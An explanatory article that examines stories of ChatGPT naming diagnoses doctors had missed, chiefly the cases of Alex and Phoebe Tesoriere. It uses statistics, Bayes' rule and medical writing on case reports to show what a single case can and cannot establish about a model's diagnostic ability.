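# Claims that an AI model made a diagnosis doctors missed, and how to judge them

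## The claim that an AI model found what doctors missed

Since 2023, patients and their families have reported that a chatbot named a disease that doctors had missed. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, so they can respond to a typed list of symptoms. The best-known reports concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people consult it every week for wellness advice. In Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), the NPR correspondent Katia Riddle wrote that stories of ChatGPT giving lifesaving medical advice surface online "with increasing frequency".

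Each of these stories is an anecdote, a report of one case that reached the reader because of its outcome rather than through sampling. Researchers have separately run controlled studies that score models and doctors on the same cases. People who argue about AI in medicine often confuse the two. Some infer a success rate from a story, which can't provide one. Others notice that stories are weak evidence and wrongly conclude that the models must be weak too.

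### Alex and the 17 doctors

The most widely repeated case is that of a boy called Alex, first reported in TODAY's *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* in September 2023. Alex was four when the pain began, during the COVID-19 lockdown. Without a daily painkiller he had huge meltdowns. He started chewing things, so his mother, Courtney, took him to a dentist, who found no dental cause and suspected he was grinding his teeth. An orthodontist thought his palate was too small and fitted an expander, and for a while he seemed better.

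Then Alex stopped growing taller. A pediatrician blamed the pandemic, and later referred him to physical therapy because his left and right sides seemed out of balance. He led with his right foot and brought the left one along behind. A neurologist diagnosed his severe headaches as migraines, and he saw an ear, nose and throat doctor about his exhaustion. A physical therapist suggested he might have Chiari malformation, an abnormality where the skull meets the spine. The family also saw another pediatrician, two internists and a musculoskeletal doctor without finding the cause. Courtney counted 17 doctors in three years.

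In 2023 Courtney opened a ChatGPT account and typed in the notes from Alex's MRI scans line by line. She also chose to mention that Alex would not sit cross-legged, because she thought it meant that something structural could be wrong. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place so that it stretches abnormally. Courtney joined a Facebook group for families of children with the syndrome, and their stories sounded like Alex's. She booked an appointment with a new neurosurgeon and told her what she suspected. The surgeon looked at the MRI images and pointed out a hidden form of spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine, and the place where the cord was stuck. Alex had an operation to free the cord a few weeks before the article came out.

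A neurosurgeon made the diagnosis from scans after a parent brought her a chatbot's suggestion. The headline shortened this to "ChatGPT found the diagnosis", and other outlets shortened it further. Radiology Business' *After seeing 17 different doctors, boy with rare condition receives diagnosis* says ChatGPT "produced immediate answers", but Courtney had described spending the night at the computer. Becker's *ChatGPT diagnosis spinal condition missed by 17 specialists* calls all 17 doctors specialists, although the original article includes pediatricians and internists.

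The case also predates reasoning models, the language models that developers train to work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Andrew Beam, a Harvard researcher whom TODAY interviewed about the case, described the ChatGPT of 2023 as recalling things it had read and predicting the next piece of text, and called it "a super high-powered medical search engine". That description was reasonable at the time, but it poorly describes what a model of late 2026 does with the same notes. For the same reason, Alex's story is weak evidence for or against current models.

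### Phoebe Tesoriere and the genetic test

In a more recent case, Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old former teacher from Cardiff, Wales, told her story to the press in April 2026. Her.ie's *Woman, 23, given rare diagnosis after putting symptoms into ChatGPT* (2026) gives the fullest account. She had always walked abnormally, which doctors attributed to a missing left hip socket. In February 2022 she collapsed at work and was diagnosed with epilepsy. During a later hospital stay she could not feel her legs, and after a clear MRI scan, she recalls, staff told her it was probably anxiety. In December 2024 doctors attributed her symptoms to Todd's paralysis, a weakness that follows a seizure. A month later she fell down the stairs, and the hospital presumed she had injured her spinal cord. In June 2025 her hair fell out in clumps.

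After another seizure, she spent 48 hours in a coma. She says a neurologist then told her that she had neither a spinal cord injury nor epilepsy, and that anxiety and trauma explained her condition. A letter followed, stating that the hospital was to treat her as a mental health patient if she came back.

She then typed her symptoms into ChatGPT: double incontinence, no feeling below the navel and the elbows, locked ankles, abnormal reflexes, epilepsy, hair loss and an inability to walk. Hereditary spastic paraplegia (HSP) "came up as an option". HSP is a group of rare inherited disorders that make the legs progressively weak and stiff. She took the suggestion to her GP and had a genetic test, which in August 2025 confirmed a complex form of HSP that affects all four limbs.

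### How doctors reach and confirm a diagnosis

A doctor uses what the patient reports and what an examination finds to build a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Common conditions usually go near the top. Medical students learn this as "when you hear hoofbeats, think of horses, not zebras". Tests then shorten the list. For example, according to NHS 111 Wales' *Spastic paraplegia, hereditary*, doctors have to rule out other causes of stiffness and weakness, such as multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy, before diagnosing hereditary spastic paraplegia (HSP). They may scan the brain and spine, analyse the fluid around them and, in some cases, order a genetic test.

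Doctors judge a diagnosis against a reference standard, which is the test, procedure or expert judgement they accept as deciding what the patient has. Reference standards differ in how much they depend on the person applying them. For Alex it was a surgeon's reading of images, and the surgeon had already heard which disease the mother suspected. For Tesoriere it was a laboratory result. A geneticist still has to judge whether a gene variant causes disease, but what the patient has read on a screen doesn't affect whether the variant is in the sample. In that respect, her diagnosis is better supported than Alex's.

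Doctors also have a tradition of publishing puzzling cases. In a clinicopathological conference (CPC), a doctor works from a real patient's record towards a diagnosis, and the hosts then reveal the answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs the best-known series. Unlike a newspaper story, a CPC records what the doctor knew and what the right answer was, which makes it convenient for testing software. In *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*, a lecture for hospital doctors, Arjun Manrai (2025) introduced the journal's series and then showed an AI system named "Dr. CaBot" solving one of its cases.

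### Six statements inside the claim

"ChatGPT found what 17 doctors missed" contains at least six claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. The table shows how well the public record supports each one in the two cases.

| Statement | Alex | Phoebe Tesoriere |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is right. | Supported: the surgeon who treated him confirmed it. | Supported by her account of a genetic test; no clinician has confirmed it publicly. |
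| The model named the disease, at a stated rank and in a stated run. | His mother's account supports the naming. Rank and run are open. | Her account supports the naming. Rank and run are open. |
| The doctors had the same information as the model. | Open, and unlikely for the earliest doctors. | Open for the last doctors, false for the earliest. |
| The doctors missed the disease. | Supported in general; open for any particular doctor. | Supported by her account; the health board won't discuss it. |
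| The model's answer led to the confirmation. | Supported. | Supported by her account. |
| The model does this reliably, or better than doctors. | Open: one case can't settle it. | Open: one case can't settle it. |

Alex's surgeon, Holly Gilmer, spoke on the record to TODAY, and a year later she and Alex's mother discussed the case on a medical journal's podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds (*Partners in Diagnosis*, 2024). Few stories of this kind are backed by a named clinician. Alex was still recovering from the operation when the TODAY article appeared, so its readers could not yet know whether freeing the cord had ended his pain. Pain relief would have been further evidence that the cord was the cause.

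Tesoriere's reported genetic test is a stronger kind of confirmation, but it is less well documented. HSP is a group of about 80 diseases, as the neurologist Darius Ebrahimi-Fakhari of Boston Children's Hospital explains in UMass Chan's *Jack's story*, so a full genetic confirmation should name a gene. The press accounts name none. Her.ie also says that an infection with the bacterium MRSA, three days after birth, mutated her gene and caused the disease. This is hard to reconcile with an inherited disorder, since people with the complicated form have usually received a faulty gene from both parents, according to NHS 111 Wales. Somebody garbled the genetics between the clinic and the newspaper, and the news of the test result came by the same route. Her sister Yasmin Tesoriere, in *I'm raising £5000 to provide my sister with the wheelchair*, gives a matching diagnosis, "Complex HSQ (Hereditary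 Spastic Quadriplegia)", but mentions neither a genetic test nor ChatGPT. The diagnosis is probably right, but checking it would require the laboratory report.

In other stories, even a positive test leaves the diagnosis in doubt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* retells a Reddit post whose writer had been ill for a decade until ChatGPT pointed to a variant in the MTHFR gene. The writer said that seven to twelve percent of people have this variant. If so, testing a hundred strangers would find about ten carriers, so a positive result alone is weak evidence that the variant caused the writer's illness. The writer's doctor agreed that the explanation made sense, and most of the symptoms went away within months. Both facts are some evidence for the diagnosis, but neither is a reference standard.

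In both main cases, the only evidence that ChatGPT named the disease is the word of the person who used it, and neither person has published the conversation. The disease's position in the answer matters because a chatbot asked about a puzzling illness will often return a list. A disease listed first is close to an answer, while one listed ninth is one of many things a patient might ask a doctor to test for. The number of attempts matters too, because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different lists. If someone asks five times, rewording the symptoms each time, a story normally reports the attempt that worked.

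The accounts of both cases are inconsistent about ChatGPT's part in finding the diagnosis. In one passage of the TODAY article, ChatGPT "suggested" tethered cord syndrome; in another, Courtney "eventually found" it, which could mean after a long night of questions or by reading elsewhere. The Her.ie reporter wrote that HSP "came up as an option" for Tesoriere, but Jen Thomas (2026), in *Woman, 23, hospitalised after putting symptoms into ChatGPT*, wrote that ChatGPT "instantly came back with a diagnosis". Thomas used the same quotations as the other reporters and pictures from the same news agency, so this is probably livelier wording rather than further evidence.

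The accounts don't identify the model version either. By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT offered reasoning models even to free users, so Tesoriere may or may not have used one. Courtney may have used GPT-4, which became the strongest model in ChatGPT in March 2023. If so, nobody can now repeat her query through OpenAI's public services, even with the MRI notes, because OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and ended developers' access to it in October 2026.

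Sometimes the software may not have named a disease at all. Riddle's article for Michigan Public opens with Bethany Crystal, a New York consultant who woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. ChatGPT told her that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk, and doctors then diagnosed an autoimmune disorder that lowers the number of platelets in the blood. This may well have been excellent advice about urgency, but no doctor had missed anything. *Stovky návštev lekárov bez výsledkov. Matke pomohla umelá inteligencia odhaliť diagnózu dcéry* (2026), published in September by the Slovak news site Noviny.sk, describes Hilary Eaton of Boston, whose seven-year-old daughter Olivia had been through years of specialists and genetic analyses. In its account, the turning point came when Eaton began using AI to sort and connect the records that had piled up, which is useful but a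 different skill from diagnosis.

Courtney's 17 doctors and ChatGPT worked from different information. The dentist saw Alex because he chewed things, and the pediatrician who blamed the pandemic saw him because he had stopped growing. Courtney says each specialist kept to one area and nobody would "solve for the greater problem", which suggests that ChatGPT may have been the first to receive the whole history in one place. She also gave it a clue that she had picked out because she already suspected a structural cause. The doctors, unlike ChatGPT, could examine Alex. He had a mark like a birthmark above his buttocks, of a kind that can point to hidden spina bifida, but Courtney says nobody saw it.

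The most important information missing from the public record is what the MRI notes said. A radiologist normally writes such notes. If they mentioned the spina bifida or an unusual position of the cord, ChatGPT connected a finding a doctor had already written down with the symptoms of a known syndrome. If they described a normal spine, ChatGPT identified the syndrome from the symptoms despite the written report, which would be far more impressive.

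Timing partly explains ChatGPT's advantage over Tesoriere's earlier doctors. The list she gave ChatGPT included her hair loss in June 2025, which no doctor in 2022 could have known about. The neurologist who saw her after the coma is a fairer comparison, since by then nearly everything on her list had happened and the hospital could test her reflexes directly. It is unknown whether that neurologist had her full history, including her childhood gait.

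A doctor has missed a disease only if it was there at the time, with signs the doctor could reasonably have picked up. Courtney complains that no one found a diagnosis that explained all of Alex's symptoms, and nothing in the record contradicts her. But TODAY did not list all 17 doctors, and none of them gives their side of the story. The physical therapist who thought of Chiari malformation had the right kind of problem, a structural one, but at the wrong end of the spine. Gilmer said that doctors often find these conditions soon after birth but can overlook the outward marks, and that the syndrome is hard to diagnose in young children. Courtney went to a "new" neurosurgeon, but it is unclear whether an earlier one had looked at the same scans, which would be the clearest miss in the story.

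Tesoriere describes several wrong explanations for her symptoms, and anxiety seems to have stopped the search for a cause. She also recalls a specialist telling her that an MRI of her hip at age 15 had shown signs of nerve deterioration, but that doctors "would not have known to pick it up". Cardiff and Vale University Health Board said it was sorry about her experience and declined to comment on an individual case.

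The sequence of events is the best-supported part of both stories. Courtney took the AI model's suggestion to a surgeon, who found the tethered cord. Tesoriere took hers to her GP and had the test. Accounts of her case differ slightly on dates. Michael Slavin (2026), in *Teacher, 23, who thought she had anxiety is hospitalised*, puts months between the ChatGPT answer and the diagnosis, while Tesoriere speaks of weeks between hearing that it was anxiety and learning what it was. The gap cannot have been more than about three months, since the hair loss began in June and the result came in August. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease*, describes ChatGPT's role as "pivotal", but it adds no independent evidence because its text is labelled AI-generated and it refers back to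 press articles.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Courtney had kept pushing for a diagnosis for three years and might have reached Gilmer anyway. The Facebook group also helped persuade her.

An answer can also lead to a confirmed diagnosis without being that diagnosis. *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), published by OpenAI itself, describes how Lauren Bannon entered months of symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT. It suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, and an antibody test for it. The test showed high antibody levels, scans and a biopsy followed, and the biopsy revealed thyroid cancer. Bannon believes she was treated in time to stop the cancer from spreading. But ChatGPT had suggested a different disease, so its answer would be wrong if marked strictly against the cancer diagnosis.

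Neither case is much evidence of whether a model does this regularly, or does it better than doctors. Judging that requires the hit rate, the share of all cases put to the model in which it names the right diagnosis, which can't be calculated without knowing how many cases were tried. Nobody knows how many parents typed in a child's MRI notes that same year and got a wrong or useless answer. Riddle's article does include one bad outcome. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient with testicular cancer whom an AI had advised to try ivermectin, a drug against parasites. A formal study can count the failures along with the successes. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (June 2026) reported on one such study of people with long-unexplained illness. The word "some" in the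 headline suggests that the model did not help every patient, which a single success like Alex's cannot show.

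## What one confirmed case can establish

Suppose a case passes the first five checks in the table above. A laboratory has confirmed the disease, the patient has published the whole conversation, the doctors had the same record, and the model put the right disease first on its only attempt. The case is nearly enough by itself to establish an existence claim, that the model can make such a diagnosis. It can't establish a rate claim, that the model does so often or in some stated share of cases, or a comparative claim, that it does so more often than doctors, because both require facts about other patients.

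### The model can do this

The argument for the existence claim runs as follows:

1. The patient has the disease.
2. The model named the disease when it received the patient's record.
3. Nothing in the record or the questions had already given the disease away.
4. So the model can name this disease from a record like this one.

Good documentation can settle the three premises. The conclusion is harder to judge because "can" has more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die, and so was able to roll a six in a simple sense of "able". The philosopher Alfred Mele contrasts this with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. One success proves ability only in the simple sense, but people who say that ChatGPT can diagnose rare diseases usually expect it to succeed again.

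The same entry separates abilities that work in a wide range of circumstances from those that work in a narrow range. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court with no wind has the narrow kind. A model might be able to name a disease only when a parent happens to mention the decisive clue, which would be a real but narrow ability.

AI researchers build repetition into their definitions of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. Below a tiny threshold, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold, set to exclude "lucky guesses", the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, results vary a lot. One success is strong evidence that the task isn't practically impossible for the model, but it doesn't show that the model can solve it reliably. *The Master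 Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires robustness, meaning that average performance must stay significantly above a baseline and must not collapse when the wording changes slightly.

The standard applies to failures too. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a model may fail a single test item because of an unstable run, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads its answer. A screenshot of a chatbot's mistake therefore has the same limits as evidence that a success story has.

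The die comparison exaggerates the role of luck, because a die has only six faces. A program that picked at random from a list of a thousand diseases would be right about once in a thousand tries. If a model gets a case right, and nobody selected that case for its outcome, the model almost certainly used the symptoms to reach its answer. Judging how well it does this in general requires its success rate over many cases.

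### The model does this often

Inferring a rate from the case requires three premises: that the case resembles the cases the claim is about, that nobody picked it because the model had succeeded, and that one case is enough to estimate a rate. Cases from newspaper stories fail the second premise, since the model's failures rarely become stories. They often fail the first as well, because a child with three years of notes and a parent who picks out the important clue is not a typical patient. Even if both premises held, the size of the sample would still be in question.

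A hospital randomly picks one patient from those whose puzzling illnesses it has since diagnosed. It gives the model the patient's record from before the diagnosis, once, and the model names the right disease. The observed hit rate is one out of one, or 100%. Statisticians would attach a 95% confidence interval to that figure, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time over many repetitions.

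The exact version, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, leaves out hit rates that fit the result too badly. A hit rate is too low if it would produce a result at least this good less than 2.5% of the time, and too high if it would produce a result at least this bad less than 2.5% of the time. In a single trial, the probability of a success is the hit rate, so every rate below 2.5% is too low. No hit rate is too high to fit a success. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from 2.5%, which is one correct diagnosis in 40 cases, to 100%.

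The formula in most introductory courses gives a very different answer. For an observed rate p in n trials, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of p. When p is 100%, the standard error and the width of the interval are both zero, as if one success had proved that the model is always right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula for small tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when samples are large.) In their simulations, even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

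Some statisticians consider the exact interval wider than necessary and recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian calculation. For one success in one trial, the Wilson interval runs from about 21% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all hit rates equally probable gives about 16% to 99%. These lower ends are more encouraging than the exact interval's 2.5%, but the difference comes from the method. The Bayesian calculation, for example, starts with a 95% probability that the hit rate is above 5%, before any case is considered. With so little data, the choice of method matters about as much as the result, and all three intervals are still consistent with a model that fails three times out of four.

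More cases narrow the range quickly. If the model got three out of three randomly drawn cases right, the lower end of the exact interval would rise to 29%. Ten out of ten would raise it to 69%, and twenty out of twenty to 83%.

A single success can also help compare two specific hypotheses. Suppose the model solves either 5% or 50% of such cases. One unselected success is 10 times as likely if the rate is 50% as it is if the rate is 5%, so it favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.05 = 10.

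That is a lot of evidence from one patient. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds on the stronger model by ten. Someone who thought the weaker model nine times as probable as the stronger should now put the odds at 10 to 9 in favour of the stronger, a probability of about 53%. Dismissing such a case as "just one example" is a mistake, provided the reader would also have heard about it if the model had failed.

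A failure is evidence for the weaker model, but it counts for less than a success does for the stronger one. The weaker model fails 95% of the time and the stronger one 50%, so one failure favours the weaker by 1.9 to 1, and four favour it by about 13 to 1. One success and four failures together therefore slightly favour the weaker model, but someone who heard only about the success would have evidence of 10 to 1 for the stronger.

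The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to this style of reasoning in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014). One hypothesis may fit the data worse than another, Mayo writes, "but so what?" The comparison does not show that there is good evidence for or against either of them. For example, a success also favours a hit rate of 2% over one of 0.2% by 10 to 1, though a tool with either rate would be nearly useless. The hypothesis that best fits the success is that the model is never wrong, which hardly anyone believes. Richard Royall, the statistician Mayo is criticising, accepted that likelihoods only compare hypotheses and saw no fault in that. They disagree about whether such comparisons are worth making, but on either view, a ratio of 10 to 1 does not justify concluding that the hit rate is 50%.

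### The model does this more often than doctors

Comparing a model with doctors requires a hit rate for each, on the same cases and with the same information. Each case can end in one of four ways: both find the disease, neither does, only the model does, or only the doctors do. The stories all come from cases where only the model was right.

One confirmed case can't show whether the model or the doctors find a disease more often. Suppose the model and the doctors both review the records of 100 patients who have the disease. Both find it in 40 patients and both miss it in 35. The model alone finds it in 10, and the doctors alone find it in 15. The doctors find 55 cases and the model finds 50, yet ten patients can truthfully say that the model found what doctors had missed. If the 10 and the 15 were swapped, the model would find 55 cases and the doctors 50, and fifteen patients could say the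 same thing.

Even an unselected case of this kind is weaker evidence for the comparative claim than for the rate claim. A model that was only as good as the doctors would win half of its disagreements with them, while a model that won every disagreement would be certain to win this one. The case can therefore favour the model being better, rather than equally good, by at most 2 to 1.

The number of doctors in the story adds little evidence. Seventeen doctors who see one patient are not seventeen independent trials, because they all face the same unusual illness, and the later ones may read what the earlier ones wrote. Bowyer and colleagues studied a similar problem in tests where several questions refer to the same passage of text. If the passage is hard for a model, the model will tend to get all of its questions wrong, and methods that ignored this gave intervals that missed the true value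 too often. They also found that giving two models the same questions helps when comparing them, because if both tend to do worse on the hard ones, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. A study that gives the same patient records to a model and to doctors can benefit in the same way.

### How medicine defends single cases

Doctors have long argued about how much they can learn from one patient. Evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials near the top of its hierarchy of evidence and case reports near the bottom. Three papers defend the case report, or something close to it, and each sets conditions that can apply to an AI diagnosis.

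Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, argues that the hierarchy of evidence is meant only for the final evaluation of treatments and tests, and that medicine also needs a way to notice new things. Case reports have "high sensitivity for detecting novelty", so they catch many real discoveries, but they also raise some false alarms, which makes them less reliable as a basis for decisions. In a review of 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects, further investigation showed that 35 were clearly correct.

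Vandenbroucke also describes a false alarm that lasted a century. The first reported patient with aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, was a young pregnant woman in 1888, and pregnancy stayed on the list of possible causes from then on. Vandenbroucke and colleagues eventually questioned the link, partly because so few further reports had appeared even though an enormous number of women had been pregnant since. They could reason this way only because they had a rough idea of that number, the denominator.

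The figure of 35 out of 47 does not apply to chatbot stories. A report that a drug caused a side effect is a claim that the drug can cause it, which later research can test. Most chatbot stories also reach the public through patients and newspapers rather than doctors writing for other doctors.

Vandenbroucke asks the writer of a case report to state what people had expected, "even if only in terms of very crude numbers", and to explain how the case differs. Such reports work because doctors know roughly how a disease usually develops. This knowledge serves as a control group, so they notice when a patient's illness takes another course. In 2023 many people expected that a chatbot could not find a rare disease after a series of doctors had failed, and Alex's case contradicted this. By late 2026 it is much less surprising for a model to name a rare disease, so readers learn less from another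 such case. Most readers have no similar basis for judging claims about how often models succeed, since they have never watched a model work through a hundred puzzling patients.

Vandenbroucke derives a "rule of four" from a review of how doctors discovered that substances at work were making people ill. A single doctor or agency has to see at least four cases within a fairly short time, and the exposure has to multiply the risk at least fourfold. Chatbot stories are scattered across news sites and social media, and nobody who collects them sees the unsuccessful conversations. A clinic that recorded every chatbot suggestion its patients brought in, and what the tests then showed, would be in a much better position to judge such claims.

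Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further. They argue that one well-documented report can sometimes prove that a drug harmed a patient, with no need for a later study to confirm it. They describe four types of evidence that can do this:

- The damage consists of the drug itself, as when a kidney stone is made of the drug triamterene.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers where someone has applied aspirin.
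- A laboratory or skin test reproduces the reaction with the drug and not without it.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism matches one found in the product.

They compare these types to catching a suspect red-handed, watching the crime, reconstructing it, and finding the suspect's DNA at the scene. In each, the evidence in the patient leaves almost no room for another explanation.

To meet this standard, an AI diagnosis needs both proof that the patient has the disease, such as a clear genetic test result, and proof that the diagnosis came from the model. The best evidence that it came from the model would be a complete, dated conversation in which the name of the disease first appears in the model's answer, before any doctor or relative had mentioned it. Neither Courtney nor Phoebe Tesoriere has published such a conversation, so neither case meets the standard, though both still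 could if the records survive.

Aronson and Hauben also warn about innocent bystanders. If triamterene makes up only a small part of a kidney stone, the stone may have formed for other reasons and collected the drug afterwards. A model can likewise be a bystander if a doctor orders the decisive test for independent reasons.

The conclusion from even their definitive cases "will always be related to the person affected", they write, and researchers still need separate data to measure how large the risk is. Likewise, a perfectly documented case would show that an AI model can make a diagnosis doctors missed, but not how often it gets such diagnoses right.

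*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) comes closest to allowing a broader conclusion from one case. It begins with a child who had a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blows into the child's mouth while someone blocks the clear nostril. The bead came out at once.

They then calculate how strong this evidence is. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed in place for 720 ten-second periods, and it came out in the one period when the mother blew. To avoid dividing by zero, they count half a success in those 720 periods. The success rate with the technique was then (1/1)/(0.5/720) = 1,440 times the rate without it. If the technique did nothing, the chance that the bead would come out in that period was 1 in 720.

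Despite these numbers, they did not recommend the technique based on one child. They noted that people tend to report successes and not failures, so they looked for a series of cases. They found one in which the technique worked for 15 of 19 children, and decided this was enough without a randomised trial. The exact 95% interval for 15 out of 19 is 54% to 94%, which is wide but much narrower than the 2.5% to 100% for one child.

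One suggested rule of thumb is that an effect is probably real if the treatment multiplies the rate of success by more than ten and chance would produce the result less than 1% of the time. Effects are easiest to recognise when they come quickly in a condition that was stable beforehand. Smaller effects have misled doctors badly. Hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene both looked beneficial in non-randomised studies, with relative risks of around two.

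Whether an AI diagnosis passes this test can depend on the unit counted. If a child goes three years without a diagnosis, or about 1,095 nights, and a parent then gets the answer in one night with a chatbot, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2,190 and a probability of about 1 in 1,095. Both pass easily, but nobody was trying to diagnose the child every night. If the unit is the consultation, and 17 doctors had failed before the chatbot succeeded, the ratio drops to 34, which still passes, but the probability rises to about 6%, which does not.

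The evidence in an undiagnosed case changes over time. New symptoms appear, test results accumulate, and the family learns which details matter, so whoever looks at the case last has the best chance of solving it.

Glasziou and colleagues argue that even a very large effect can't by itself show that one treatment works better than another. One of their examples is an operation for heartburn that cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%. They conclude that the operation obviously works, but that only randomised trials can show whether it works better than drugs or other operations. Likewise, the fact that a model obviously finds some diseases doesn't show that it finds them better than doctors do.

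### Uses for a single case

One properly documented case can disprove the claim that no chatbot has ever named a disease that doctors had missed. Karl Popper, as Vandenbroucke explains, thought that observations strike people when they contradict what they believed, and so push them towards new theories. A counterexample found by searching through a million conversations is as good as one drawn at random, so disproving such a claim is the one use of a story that selection does not weaken. But it shows little about how often chatbots succeed, since a model that succeeded once in a million tries would also disprove the claim.

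A case can also suggest what to study. The recent editorial *Scope and Prospects of Case Reports in Contemporary Medical Literature* describes case reports as a basis for testable hypotheses, and some have proved very useful. Sildenafil, for instance, became a successful drug after researchers noticed a side effect of a medicine for high blood pressure. Courtney's complaint that each specialist kept to one area suggests the hypothesis that models help most when a patient's findings are spread across several specialties. Researchers could test this by giving a model the full records of many patients, then only the part that each specialist saw, and comparing how often it makes the right diagnosis.

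For the patient concerned, the case may matter more than any study. Before a test, the AI's hit rate helps the patient decide whether the test is worth its cost and risk. A suggestion with a 5% chance of being right may justify a blood sample, but hardly an operation. Once a decisive test has confirmed the disease, the hit rate no longer matters to the patient, because the diagnosis rests on the test, regardless of who or what suggested it.

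Only a decisive test can settle a diagnosis regardless of why the disease was suspected. After a weaker test, like the one for the common MTHFR variant, it still matters how good the reasons were for suspecting the disease. The next patient who types in a list of symptoms has no test result yet, so they need to know how often the model is right.

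## How common the disease is and how often doctors miss it

How likely a patient is to have a disease that an AI model suggests depends on the model's hit rate and also on the disease's base rate, which is how common it is among similar patients before anyone looks at this one. People often confuse this with the base rate in stories about missed diagnoses, which is how often doctors miss or delay them. Someone who has read that doctors make millions of diagnostic errors a year may find a chatbot's suggestion more believable. A high error rate does make it more likely that a patient has some undiagnosed disease, but it hardly helps to decide which of several thousand diseases that is.

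### How likely a suggested disease is

Suppose 1 in 10,000 patients with certain symptoms has a particular disease. A model names the disease for 90% of the patients who have it and for 1% of those who don't. In a million such patients, 100 have the disease, and the model names it for 90 of them. It also names it for 9,999 of the 999,900 who don't have it. So it names the disease for 10,089 patients, and only 90 of them, about 0.9%, have it.

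Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It divides the probability of having the disease and hearing its name by the total probability of hearing its name:

0.90 × 0.0001 / (0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0089

The patient needs to know how often people have the disease when the model names it. Many people would guess about 90%, because they are thinking of how often the model names the disease when the patient has it. All 90 patients with the disease could truthfully report that the model got it right, but the model wrongly suggested the same disease to 9,999 others.

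Earlier tests can greatly change the result. If one of 10,000 patients with these symptoms has the disease, and doctors find another explanation for 9,950 of the others, the patient with the disease is one of the remaining 50. With a prior probability of 1 in 50 and the same model, the probability after the model names the disease is about 65%. The doctors who missed the disease raised its probability 200-fold by ruling out the alternatives, and the model then raised it about 30-fold. Courtney could type in Alex's MRI notes only because a doctor had ordered the scan.

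This calculation assumes that the model's error rates stay the same, but they may not. Once doctors have ruled out the common explanations, many of the remaining patients will have other unusual diseases that look similar. If the model wrongly named the disease for 5% of them instead of 1%, the 65% would fall to 27%.

For most diseases, though, an error rate of 1% is too pessimistic. There are over 6,000 known rare diseases (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024, *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*), so a model that lists ten diseases per patient can name each one for at most 0.17% of patients on average. At that error rate, the original 0.9% becomes about 5%. But a model will name some diseases far more often than average, especially those whose symptoms are vague or resemble those of many other illnesses.

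The base rate also determines how many people are tested unnecessarily. Doctors would have to test 112 patients to find one with the disease if the prior were 1 in 10,000, but only about three to find two if it were 1 in 50. The test itself may also be wrong. If it came back positive for 1% of healthy patients, then at the lower prior about 100 of the 9,999 people who got a wrong suggestion from the chatbot would also get a false positive from the laboratory, slightly more than the 90 true cases.

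Even patients whose test is negative may have spent weeks believing that they had a progressive disease. A chatbot that lists ten diseases gives patients up to ten things to worry about and their doctor up to ten to rule out. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues warn in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023) that catching more diseases merely by accepting more false alarms "should not be considered 'improving diagnosis'". Their estimate of harm covers only missed and delayed diagnoses, so it leaves out the harm from unnecessary tests and from treatment for diseases that patients don't have.

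### How often doctors miss a diagnosis

In *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) estimated that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. This is the most widely quoted figure for diagnostic errors. They counted an error only when a doctor had missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. They didn't count unusual presentations or reasonable decisions to wait and see.

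Nearly all of the estimate comes from one study of primary care visits in two health systems. A computer search flagged visits after which the patient unexpectedly went into hospital or came back within 14 days. Two reviewers then read samples of the records. They found errors in 20.9% of the visits that preceded a hospital stay, 5.4% of those that preceded another unscheduled visit, and 2.1% of the visits that the search had not flagged. The unflagged visits account for 80% of the errors in the estimate because there were so many of them, almost 194,000. But the 2.1% is based on 13 errors in 614 records, so its exact 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. That uncertainty alone could put the national figure anywhere between roughly 3% and 8%.

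Singh and colleagues think the true rate could be well over 5%, partly because their search was poor at finding errors in uncommon diseases. The 5% figure therefore covers few of the diseases in chatbot stories.

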